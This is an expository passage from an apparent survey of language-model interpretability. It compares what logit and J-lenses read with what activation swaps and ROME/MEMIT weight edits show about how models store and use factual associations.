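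The directions for European countries probably overlap, and the edits may also have been too strong. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, a page with an interactive version of the method, notes that swaps in smaller models are easy to overdo and need fewer layers. The Germany result weakens the claim that the model was using the particular "France" direction that the edit removes, but not the finding that the answers follow the country that the edit adds.

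Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues raises a similar doubt. They removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Scores on MMLU's multiple-choice questions hardly changed. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, Sonnet 4.5's score fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Some factual questions therefore don't seem to need the kind of direction that a swap edits. This is compatible with successful swaps, because a swap also adds a rival direction. A model might answer correctly without the direction for "France" by using other traces of the country in the cell, but still follow a strong direction for "China" when one is present.

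Another possibility is that the edit itself contains the answer. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that the vector for "Paris" might be close to the vector for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. In that case, the difference between "Japan" and "France" would be about the same as the difference between "Tokyo" and "Paris", and replacing the country would push the model towards "Tokyo" even if it never looked up Japan's capital.

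Neel Nanda, who wrote the review, saw signs of this when his team tried swaps on two-step facts in Qwen 3.6 27B. In his part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), he reports that swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. He suspects that the test set contained too many related pairs, such as France and Paris.

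The Gemma results count against the simplest version of this explanation. The logit-lens swap uses the output vectors for "France" and "Japan" directly, so any such relationship between them should have helped it most, yet it succeeded for only 2% of pairs at layer 20. The J-lens directions could still be related in the same way. One could test this by swapping "Paris" for "Tokyo" at the country's token and checking whether that works at the same layers as swapping the country. Gurnee and colleagues made a similar comparison on two-step facts in Sonnet 4.5 and found that swapping the intermediate took effect earlier than swapping the answer.

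### The stored fact stays the same

None of these edits changes the weights, so a swap lasts for one run. It changes which country's facts the model retrieves, but not the facts themselves. In *JLence*, the swap changed the currency along with the capital, whereas a weight edit that changed only the capital would have left the currency as the euro.

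## Paired tests: words that are readable but not used, and the reverse

The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" never mentions Texas, and neither does its answer, "Austin". In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers it and found that the model used an internal representation of Texas. Replacing that representation with one of California changed the answer to "Sacramento".

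Two-step facts like this one are useful for comparing what a lens reads with what a model uses. In a one-step fact, the country is in the prompt and the capital is the output, so a lens that finds either word may only be detecting the input or the next word. In this two-step fact, the model has to supply "Texas" itself. A researcher can look for the word in a cell, swap it for another in the same cell, and see whether the answer changes to match.

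### Texas at two tokens

Zahedi and colleagues did this on the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B-it, with 46 questions about US cities and 51 about cities elsewhere, where the unstated step is a country rather than a state. The model correctly answered 25 of the US questions and 30 of the others. Most of its wrong answers gave the intermediate step instead of the final answer, such as "Florida" for a question about Tampa.

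In the Dallas question, "Texas" is readable at the token "Dallas" and, in much higher layers, at the final token, "is". The table compares these two places. A word counts as readable when a lens ranks it in the top five.

| | At the city's name | At the final token |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens reads the state (US median) | From layer 7 | From layer 23 |
| Logit lens reads the state (US median) | From layer 22 | From layer 25 |
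| J-lens swap gives the new capital, US cities | 92% | At most 8% |
| J-lens swap gives the new capital, other cities | 98% | At most 22% |
| Copying the whole cell changes the answer | Up to layer 24 | From layer 25 |

The two tests give matching results at the city's name. A wrong state, taken from another question, never entered either lens's top five there, so the lenses weren't just listing states at every US city. Replacing "Texas" with "California" worked as often as copying the whole cell from a question about Oakland, and random edits never worked. Edits using directions from the logit lens worked for only 38% of US pairs and 25% of the others.

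These swaps were twice as strong as those in the country-to-capital experiment, so the higher success rate doesn't mean that two-step facts are easier to redirect. Swapping the city's own name, such as "Dallas" for "Oakland", worked 65% of the time for US cities and 85% for the others, less often than swapping the state or country. By the middle layers, the rest of the model seems to rely more on where the city is than on which city it is.

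At the final token, the J-lens showed the state before the capital in 92% of US questions, as we would expect if the model finds the state first and then the capital. The results for cities outside the US are harder to interpret. In 77% of those questions, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country, or earlier. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that the model has memorised a shortcut from the city to the capital.

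But swapping one country for another worked 98% of the time, and changing Spain should have had no effect if the model went straight from "Barcelona" to "Madrid". Perhaps words don't always become readable in the order the model computes them. The model may also be able to go either directly or through the country, and take the longer route when an edit writes a new country strongly into the cell.

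### Is the second "Texas" really unused?

Copying whole cells shows which token the answer depends on at each layer. Up to layer 24, replacing the cell at "Dallas" with the one from the Oakland question changes the answer, and replacing the final token's cell does nothing. From layer 25, only replacing the final token's cell changes the answer. "Texas" is readable in that cell at layer 25, but swapping it for "California" almost never produces "Sacramento". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't use the state at the final token, and that it computes the capital from the copy of the state at the city's name.

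The phrase "doesn't use" needs some qualification, because the late swap in the Dallas question made the model answer "California". A caption elsewhere in the paper says the late swap leaves the answer at "Austin", but the worked example shows that it can change the output. The success rate counts only the new capital as a success, so it doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. If many failed swaps produced the name of a state, the direction has a strong effect on the next word and little effect on the lookup of the capital.

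We still can't tell from this what effect "Texas" had before the edit. The swap also adds a large amount of "California", which may have affected the output directly, as a push would, so the original "Texas" could have had no effect.

Several things could also explain why "California" didn't lead to "Sacramento". The final token may have received the capital from "Dallas" along with the state, in a form the lenses couldn't yet read. The lookup could also have started at the final token just before the edit, since "Austin" became readable there at layer 26. Or the upper layers may look up the capital from a representation of Texas that the J-lens direction doesn't capture. Copying the whole cell can't distinguish between these explanations, because the copied cell might already contain "Sacramento".

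The evidence therefore supports the narrower conclusion that, at the final token, the model doesn't find the capital by using the J-lens direction for "Texas". Even this may have exceptions, since the late swap worked for up to 22% of the pairs outside the US.

Zahedi and colleagues also found readable answers that they didn't test with edits. They asked Gemma for the capital of the country where the Sydney Opera House stands, and told it to think step by step. The J-lens ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark from layer 25, before the model had written any reasoning. On two-fact questions that Gemma answered correctly, the right answer ranked first somewhere before the reasoning in 43% of cases with the J-lens and 39% with the logit lens. A plausible wrong answer ranked first in at most 5%. The model may use this early answer, or it may work it out again from the steps it writes.

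### Spiders, ants and smuggled answers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports similar tests on larger models. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" in the model's middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", the top answer became "6".

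They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The intended new answer came first in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They made the edit at every token, so these rates show that the models use the intermediate word, but not at which token they use it.

As with the country swaps, the edit might already contain the answer, here because the direction for "ant" includes some "6". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate with swapping the answer, applying each at different ranges of layers. If swapping the intermediate worked only because the edit contained the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier across successful trials.

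This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* accepts this evidence, although the reviewer's reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B included prompts where the two swaps worked about equally well. The control is also probably weaker when the answer is a number, because number words swapped poorly in Sonnet's one-step tests. An early swap of "8" for "6" might therefore fail because the directions are poor.

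In a second control, Gurnee and colleagues tested how much of the model's representation of an intermediate takes part in the computation. They took prompts that imply the same word, such as "China", through different clues. They averaged the cells from these prompts and subtracted the average over all intermediates, which gave them a direction for China that didn't depend on the J-lens. They then split this direction into a mixture of 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The mixture typically accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance.

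Over 90 questions, swapping the small J-lens part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, about as often as an ordinary J-lens swap. Swapping the much larger remainder worked in 28%, but in only 6% when the researchers held the J-lens part at its original value in all cells. They infer that the remainder acts mostly by causing later layers to write the new word into the J-lens part. But holding that part fixed also keeps the original word in place, where it competes with the edit, so the 6% figure may understate what the remainder can do by itself.

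The lens and the edits also identified the same layers in an arithmetic problem, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which Opus 4.5 answers correctly. At the final token, the J-lens ranked "21" first about 71% of the way up the model, "42" about eight points later, and "49" only in the last few layers. Gurnee and colleagues then changed each value without using the J-lens, by adding an average difference between cells from other problems. Changing 21 redirected the answer only at around 71%, changing 42 did so at around 79%, and changing 49 worked only near the end. The review gives this result particular weight because two separate methods agreed.

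Another of their swaps concerns the English words that researchers have read in the middle layers of models answering in other languages. When Sonnet 4.5 is asked in Chinese for the antonym of "small", it answers with the Chinese for "big", while the J-lens shows the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the output to the Chinese for "long", so the English words were not just a by-product of decoding. But according to the review, the directions for an English word and its translation probably overlap. If so, the edit may also have changed the Chinese word directly.

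### A language name with two uses

A word can be equally readable in two tasks but affect only one of them. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. They gave Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task on a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the tokens of the question.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
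| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Several questions, including the one about the author, required some further use of the language. The swap also changed "Hola" to "Bonjour" and the peseta to the franc. Across eight passages in different languages, the language's name was about equally readable in all four tasks. The swap changed the answer on nearly every trial of the upper two tasks but had little effect on the lower two.

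The experiment shows that the model doesn't need the edited direction to continue the text. Someone using only the lens might reasonably have concluded otherwise, because it showed "Spanish" during the continuation task. A model can take the language from many other features of the text, such as its spelling and grammar, which the swap doesn't change. The name could still play some part elsewhere, since the swap may have missed some of the relevant cells. If the edited tokens didn't include the passage itself, the model could still have read the language from there.

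Whether the model needs a word can also depend on the layer. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used 63 sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the J-lens direction for "France" between 38% and 54% of the way up the model hardly affected its ability to name France when asked to, but made it name France about five times as often when asked for a different country. Removing the same direction between 75% and 92% made "France" less likely under both instructions.

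The early copy of "France" therefore seems to help the model avoid the word, while the late copy helps the model produce it. If Gurnee and colleagues had used only the naming question, they would probably have classed the early copy as readable but unused.

### One-step recall without the readable words

When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions from each cell, Sonnet 4.5's scores fell on TriviaQA but hardly changed on MMLU. The most extensive removal reduced the model's accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but had little effect on classifying sentiment or finding answers in a supplied text.

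They count one-step recall among the tasks that don't need these directions. This is hard to reconcile with their swaps on one-step facts. When they replaced the direction for France or another country with a different country's, 42 of 48 swaps produced the corresponding fact about the new country, without any extra strength. If a model can recall France's capital without the direction for "France", it isn't obvious why changing that direction should change the model's answer.

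Part of the explanation is that a swap adds a competing country, while a removal leaves the cell's other traces of France with nothing to compete against. The removal also skips the most likely next words, so it wouldn't delete "Paris" once the model was about to output it. But in a two-step question, it deletes the unstated word, and the prompt has no other copy for the model to use.

The evidence that one-step recall survives is also weaker than one would expect from the label. MMLU lists the right answer among the options, so the model only has to recognise it. Scores fall on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer, though some of that loss may come from questions that describe their subject indirectly and so need an extra step. Neither benchmark separately tests prompts like "The capital of France is". A more direct test would be to remove "France" from those prompts without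 adding another country, and compare the result with a swap at the same layers.

The most likely interpretation so far is that the direction for the country can control a one-step answer but isn't the model's only way of reaching it. Two-step answers seem to depend much more on such directions.

### Information that a model uses but a lens can't read

In the reverse case, a model uses information that does not appear in the lens readings. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage with fixed-width lines and break its own lines at about the right column, so it must track the width, but no numbers appear in the J-lens readings of the passage. Swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties leaves the line breaks where they were.

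When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for the length of a line instead, numbers became readable at twenty tokens of the same passage. The model answered "46", and the same swap changed the answer to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". Across eleven passages, the model seems to have had the count throughout but put it in a readable form only when the question required it.

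Names that take several tokens are hard to edit as well as to read. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answers "Russian", with "Tchaikovsky" as the unstated step. Swapping the J-lens directions for the first pieces of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" doesn't change the answer. The same swap with the whole-word directions from Gurnee and colleagues' extended lens changes it to "German". The composer was affecting the answer even though the J-lens had failed to read or edit it, so a failed swap is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a concept.

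In an informal online comment about Qwen 2.5 7B, Joshua Batson of Anthropic's interpretability team described a particularly clear gap between reading and editing. His example is multiplication, so it applies to stored facts only by analogy. Batson collected the cells at the equals sign and at the digits of the answer from many prompts such as "For example 7x24=168". He then patched in three kinds of replacement at each layer: the average cell for problems with a given digit in a given place, the average for problems with a given answer, and the cell from one other problem.

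At layer 20 of 28, the new answer had very little probability. Its probability rose between layers 22 and 24, and the patches had their full effect by layer 24, when the logit lens readout had barely begun to change. So a cell could determine the model's output before the logit lens could read that output from it.

A whole cell from another problem might work by carrying over the numbers to be multiplied. The digit averages make this less likely, because they combine many multiplications that share little except one digit of the answer. Batson suggests that a change of coordinates might make the answer readable at that layer, so the delay may be specific to the logit lens. The close match between the J-lens and the patches in Opus 4.5 gives this idea some support, though it comes from a different model and kind of problem.

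### A false capital in Minerva-7B

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, compared reading and editing with three methods on the same set of errors. They tested Minerva-7B, a 32-layer model trained on roughly equal amounts of Italian and English. For each of 25 facts, they presented a matching falsehood in five ways.

The model usually gave the truth when the prompt stated the falsehood openly and then asked about it. But it accepted 18 of the 25 falsehoods when the prompt took them for granted and asked about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" It made 29 errors in total.

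For each error, they looked for the true word ("Paris" in the example) in the J-lens's top ten at layers 19 to 29, and it appeared in 25 cases. They then removed the direction for the false word ("London") from every cell in those layers and reran the model. They repeated both steps with the logit lens and with a linear probe, a simple classifier they had trained to tell false premises from true ones.

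| Method | Detected the truth or the false premise (of 29 errors) | Truth appeared after the edit (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens | 25 | 13 |
| Logit lens | 21 | 12 |
| Linear probe | 14 | 0 |

The two lenses differ by four cases in reading and by one in editing. Neither difference is statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that the choice of lens matters more for reading. The automatic count in the last column includes some answers that were still wrong. Human raters accepted 11 of the J-lens corrections and judged that the edit had made three other answers worse. Removing a random direction did not correct any answers.

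In Gemma, J-lens swaps had worked far better than logit-lens swaps. Depth is one likely reason for the difference. Davide and Collovà edited layers between 61% and 94% of the way up the model, where the two lenses tend to agree, while the best swaps in Gemma were in lower layers. Also, their edit only had to stop the model from using a word, whereas a swap has to supply a new country in a form that later layers can use to look up its capital.

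In this study, the lens reads "Paris" but the edit removes "London", which limits what we can infer. A corrected answer shows that the model can answer correctly once "London" is removed, but not that it uses the "Paris" the lens found to do so. "Paris" might also appear in the lens's top ten simply because the prompt mentions the capital of France.

One of the controls suggests that the true word may have had some effect even though the model didn't output it. Removing the direction for the true word corrected none of the 25 outputs, as expected, but it changed 12 of them. Removing a random direction changed seven, and removing the direction for an unrelated word changed three.

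The contrast between reading and editing was sharpest for the probe. Davide and Collovà trained it on 640 prompts about other facts, and at layer 10 it separated false premises from true ones with 77% accuracy. Removing the probe's direction changed only three of the 25 outputs and corrected none. They conclude that being able to decode information from a model doesn't give control over its outputs.

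This is a fair conclusion about their probe, but the comparison favours the lenses. They removed the probe's direction only in layers 19 to 29, where its accuracy had fallen to about 61%. The direction also represents falsehood in general, so there is no particular reason to expect that removing it would make the model replace "London" with "Paris". It would be fairer to remove the direction around layer 10, or to train a probe to recognise the false name itself.

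## Weight edits: rewriting the association, and choosing the layer

A swap lasts for only one run, so replacing the association itself requires a weight edit. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced both ROME and causal tracing, and used the traces to choose where to edit, which was the MLP block of a middle layer at the last token of the subject. ROME works well there on short prompts about the edited fact. But later research found that tracing a particular fact gives almost no help in choosing which layer to edit for that fact.

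### How ROME edits a fact

ROME treats an MLP block as a key-value memory. For Meng and colleagues, the key, k, is the list of activations that the block's first matrix and a nonlinear step produce from the cell at "France". The second matrix, W, turns it into the value, v:

Wk = v

One matrix can hold many key-value pairs, as long as each key gives roughly its own value. On this view, the key stands for the subject and the value carries facts about it, so changing a fact means making the same key give a different value.

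To make the model name Tokyo as the capital of France, the researcher first needs France's key. Earlier words slightly affect the cell at "France", so ROME averages the key over 50 short random texts that each end in "France".

With the model's weights held fixed, an optimisation searches for the new value, a vector v\* that makes the model complete "The capital of France is" with "Tokyo" when it replaces the block's output at "France". A second term in the objective penalises changes to the model's predictions after "France is a", so that the model still treats France as a country.

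Because the key depends only on the subject, the edited block supplies the new value for every prompt about France, including questions about its currency. So v\* has to change the answer about the capital without changing the others. The "France is a" term protects those other answers only indirectly.

The last step writes the pair into the matrix:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

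The numerator is the difference between the wanted value and the value that the old matrix gives. C is the sum of kkᵀ over keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, a covariance matrix without the usual subtraction of the mean, so it shows which directions ordinary keys tend to occupy. Ŵ changes the values of those ordinary keys less, in total squared error, than any other matrix that gives v\* for k\*. The added matrix is "rank-one", meaning that it is a single column times a single row.

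### Why an edit disturbs other facts

Suppose keys and values have two numbers each, and W and C are both the identity matrix. The key to edit is (1, 0), and its new value should be (0, 1). W currently maps this key to (1, 0), so the value has to change by (−1, 1). The formula adds the column (−1, 1) times the row (1, 0) to W. The new matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), and it maps the edited key to (0, 1).

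The edit also changes the value of an unrelated fact with the key (0.6, 0.8), from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). This change, (−0.6, 0.6), is 0.6 times the change to the edited fact, and 0.6 is also the dot product of the two keys. A key at right angles to the edited one, such as (0, 1), keeps its old value.

The matrix C reduces this damage for common keys. Suppose the sample of text contains the key (0.6, 0.8) nine times, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each. C then has the rows (4.24, 4.32) and (4.32, 6.76), and the same edit moves the value for (0.6, 0.8) by only about 0.09 of the full change. But the value for the rarer key (0, 1), which did not move without C, now moves by about 0.64 of the full change in the opposite direction.

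Oskin tested how much C matters in a real 12-layer model by replacing it with the identity matrix. The rank-one edit still raised the new word to fifth place where it belonged, but everywhere else it raised the word seventy times as far as the edit with C did.

The toy example also suggests that one could predict an edit's damage in advance from how much two facts overlap. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* on 1,000 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. For each pair, they measured overlap as the cosine between the cells at the two subjects' last tokens in the unedited model. They then edited one fact and measured how far the model's output on the other shifted. Across five editing methods, the rank correlation between overlap and shift was between 0.70 and 0.92.

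That is a strong relationship, though Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of disturbance, and random pairs would probably give lower figures. Two facts can overlap without being related in meaning. In their example, an edit to a political fact changes the model's answer to a question about music.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, edits a large batch at once and spreads the change over several neighbouring layers. If K₁ holds the new keys and R the gaps between the wanted and current values, each layer's matrix changes by

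Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Unlike ROME, this formula doesn't force the new value to be exact. In the toy case with C as the identity, it would move the edited value only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5), because it weighs the new pair against the old ones. Scaling C shifts this balance. According to *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, MEMIT first finds the change needed in the subject's cell at the top layer of the range. It then works upwards from the lowest layer, giving each layer an equal share of the remaining change and recomputing the keys each time, because editing one layer alters the inputs of those above it.

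AlphaEdit (2025) adds a stricter safeguard by confining the update to directions in which the keys of preserved facts have almost no component. If (0.6, 0.8) were the key of a preserved fact, the edit could respond only to the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), and that fact's value would not change. The key (0, 1) would still be unprotected.

### What counts as overwriting a fact

The usual tests come from CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts that Meng and colleagues built to test edits. Suppose the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The model should now favour "Rome" on the prompt used for the edit and on paraphrases of it. It should still favour "Paris" on prompts about neighbours, which are other subjects, such as the Louvre, for which "Paris" was the right answer. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-2 XL passed each test.

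| | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning also made the model place many of the neighbours in Rome, while limited fine-tuning often changed the model's answer only for the exact wording of the edit. ROME was the only method tested that did well on all three measures.

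These scores are generous because they only compare the probabilities of the old and new answers. An edited model passes if "Rome" is more likely than "Paris", even if it outputs a third word. The size of the gap is more informative. After a ROME edit, the probability of the new answer was on average 98 percentage points higher than that of the old one on the edited prompt, but 63 points higher on paraphrases.

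*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* uses a stricter test that checks the text the model writes. After MEMIT edited 500 facts at once in LLaMA-3-8B, the model wrote the new answer on 494 of the 500 prompts. Most answers in CounterFact are a single token, though, and longer ones are harder to install. Success was 9 to 18 percentage points lower for four-token answers than for one-token answers in three ordinary language models, and 47 to 73 points lower in three diffusion models. A diffusion model edited to answer "trance" might write "dance", keeping only the second half of the word.

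Checking generated text also shows that the neighbour test needs a baseline from before the edit. LLaDA, one of the diffusion models, gave the right answer for only 18% of neighbours before any edit, so a score of 19% afterwards means the edit did no visible harm, although that score alone would suggest severe damage.

CounterFact's neighbours are all other subjects. The test can't reveal whether moving France's capital to Tokyo has also changed its currency.

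### What should follow from a new capital

If an edit has really replaced Paris with Tokyo as the capital of France, the model should be able to infer that the Sumida runs through the French capital, since it already stores facts about Tokyo. ROME's edits don't even carry over to the same fact in reverse. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the version that starts with Seattle, so changing both takes two edits.

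They also found that an edit can spread in unintended ways. After they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated a passage in which he collaborated with "a fellow physician", which fits the edit, but also one in which he invented the first vaccine.

Two-step questions give a more systematic test, but their difficulty depends on where the edited fact falls in the chain. When asked for the capital of the country where the Louvre stands, an edited model can succeed by saying "Tokyo", the word the edit trained it to produce. In the question about the river, "Tokyo" is only an unstated intermediate step. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested three models on 213 questions of this harder kind. With either fine-tuning or an editing method called CaKE, the models answered correctly only about 30% of the time.

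*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that GPT-2 XL, after being edited with ROME, correctly answers 61.5% of single-step questions about the edited facts and 12.5% of questions with several steps. The paper says this is because ROME edits a fact where the model stores it but doesn't edit the pathways through which the model uses it, which produces "orphaned facts" that the model can recall but can't reason with.

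The depth of the edit seems to be part of the problem. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, applied ROME at different layers and identified three failures. Later layers sometimes lacked access to the intermediate result they needed, presumably because a model that reaches "Tokyo" only near the top has too few layers left to look up a river. Edits in later layers also generalised much less well. Finally, edited models tended to give the new answer whatever the question was, so a question about the river might get the answer "Tokyo".

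He et al. raised accuracy on two-step questions by at least 15.5 percentage points by making the edit redundantly instead of once. They describe this as a 96% increase, so the single edit must have scored only about 16%. The redundant edit did more damage to other facts and made the model's writing less natural.

Editing the weights causes only part of the shortfall. Unedited models often fail two-step questions too, as Gemma did on nearly half of those about US cities. In *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026), when the researchers put the new fact in the prompt instead of editing the weights, accuracy on multi-step questions was still much lower than edit success, and the gap was wider in smaller models. A fair test therefore compares the edited model with the same model's performance on its original facts. By that standard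 the problem looks solvable, because LEGIBLE, the editing method introduced in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, scored higher on the 213 questions than the unedited models did on the original chains.

Another approach, from *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), coordinates changes along a chain of related facts during the edit while holding unaffected facts steady. On 200 questions with LLaMA3-8B, it scored 9.4% higher in relative terms than the strongest competing method, and its lead grew from 6.3% on two-step questions to 15.8% on four-step ones. However, this is again the generous score, which measures only whether the new answer is more likely than the old one.

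### Does a trace show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as evidence that they had found where GPT-2 stores facts. They edited at many combinations of layer and token, and got the best results at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Edits carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18, which is close to layer 15, where their causal traces peaked.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, pointed out that this compares two averages. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, each fact should be easier to edit at the layer where its own trace peaks, whether that is layer 5 or layer 18. They tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly.

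For each fact they measured the tracing effect at each layer, by restoring MLP outputs over five neighbouring layers at a time. They then applied ROME at nine different layers and scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. In a regression predicting the rewrite score, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

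The choice of layer matters less than the first of those figures suggests. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the difference between the last layer and the others probably accounts for much of the variation that layer explains. Nearly every edit succeeded, which also left little variation for tracing to predict.

But this ceiling can't account for the whole result. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other scores, including those for paraphrases and neighbours, and with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and another way of locating facts. They also tried MEMIT, two forms of fine-tuning, and edits that erased or strengthened the true answer instead of adding a false one. Across these tasks and methods, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left plenty of variance for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage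 points.

Causal tracing was most useful when the task resembled it: the researchers added noise to the subject, as tracing does, and trained the model to give the true answer anyway. Even then, tracing added only about 3 points with fine-tuning.

They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to. An edit at one layer can then override what five or ten other layers contribute. They still credit tracing with showing that the last subject token matters, and ROME works better there on average than at other tokens.

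### Averages over layers and single facts

The averages can match even when single facts don't. Suppose the trace peaks at layer 5 for half the facts in a model and at layer 7 for the other half, and every fact is easiest to edit at layer 6. Both average curves then peak at about layer 6, but a researcher who used a particular fact's trace to choose the layer would choose the wrong one every time.

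*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* applied a four-layer MEMIT edit at successively higher layers of LLaDA and Dream, and correlated its success rate with the average tracing effect over the same layers. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, the tracing effect dropped after the early and middle layers, but edits kept working at higher layers. The 0.98 is a little less impressive than it looks, because overlapping windows produce smooth curves, and two smooth curves that rise and fall once will often correlate well.

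Neither figure applies to individual facts, since the tracing and the editing used different sets of facts. The researchers chose their layers by trying every window and keeping the best, rather than relying on tracing. The best windows were layers 1–4 in LLaMA-3, 7–10 in Qwen2.5 and 4–7 in both LLaDA and Dream. In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model, the trace peaked at the first token of the subject, but edits worked on 91% of facts at the last token and 62% at the first.

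Other recent results also suggest that the best layer to edit depends more on the model than on the fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) found that most facts shared the same best editing layer, even though they covered very different subjects, and that existing selection methods fail to identify it. The paper proposes estimating each layer's effect from gradients instead.

For some methods the choice of layer hardly matters. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of choosing layers in Gemma 3, a model that takes images as well as text. Edits to the last three layers succeeded in 94.8% of cases, compared with 95.2% for layers chosen by causal tracing and 96.0% for layers chosen separately for each input. The differences were larger on a finer-grained test of generalisation, with scores of 70.9%,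 75.0% and 76.3% respectively. These results modestly favour tracing over a fixed choice of late layers, but they don't show that tracing beats a fixed choice of middle layers, which is the comparison that matters for ROME.

### Two explanations of the mismatch

Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit works when it changes a processing step that the subject must pass through, whether or not the model stores the fact there. If the cell at "France" must pass through layer 4 before later tokens can use it, a change at layer 4 will affect the answer even if the link to Paris comes from other layers.

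This proposal fits their evidence that several layers contribute to most facts, but they ran no editing experiments. It is also hard to reconcile with ROME's results in GPT-J, where edits worked at eight of the nine layers tested, from layer 1 to layer 25. It seems unlikely that all of these layers are necessary steps for nearly every fact. Overriding explains these results more simply. ROME optimises v\* until the model gives the new answer, so it can make the vector strong enough to outweigh whatever the other layers add. One could test the proposal by editing each fact at layers on and off its minimal path and comparing the results, preferably on two-step questions, where success isn't close to 100%.

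*Circuit-Diff* shows what a MEMIT edit changes inside Gemma-2-2B. It breaks the model's MLP outputs into many small features, which tend to respond to recognisable topics, and maps how they contribute to an answer before and after the edit. When the edit moved the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, new features appeared at the subject's last token in layers 7 to 10, and others disappeared at the final token in layers 15 to 25. The new features included ones for Italy, Romulus and Remus, and the popes. The highest-ranked lost feature responds to text about the Grand Palais in Paris.

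To check whether such features matter, the researchers switched groups of them on in the unedited model, using 24 edits. The top 5% of the new features raised the new answer's score by about 10 points, compared with 6 for the same number of features chosen by overall influence. The features that had disappeared were no better for suppressing the old answer than features chosen by overall influence.

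The new features are in the layers that MEMIT edited, so they show where the researchers put the new fact, not where the model stored the old one. Two of them appeared at the subject token in many unrelated edits and seem to reflect editing itself. The lost features are more informative because they are in layers 15 to 25, which MEMIT didn't edit. But they are in late layers at the final token, which suggests that they help to output "Paris" rather than store it. The map is also less accurate after an edit because the features come from the original model.

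### How much of a write reaches the output

Oskin studied the choice of layer differently, by measuring how much of an added vector is left at the top of the model. The test model has 12 layers and the same design as GPT-2 small. Oskin added a small vector to a tenth of the cells just below a chosen layer, then compared the resulting change in the last-layer cells with the original vector. The cosine between them was 0.11 for vectors added before layer 2 and between 0.33 and 0.81 for those added before layer 11, depending on the kind of vector. Early additions also spread more to other tokens. The change at unedited tokens was 40% as large as at edited ones for additions at layer 0, and 4% as large at layer 11.

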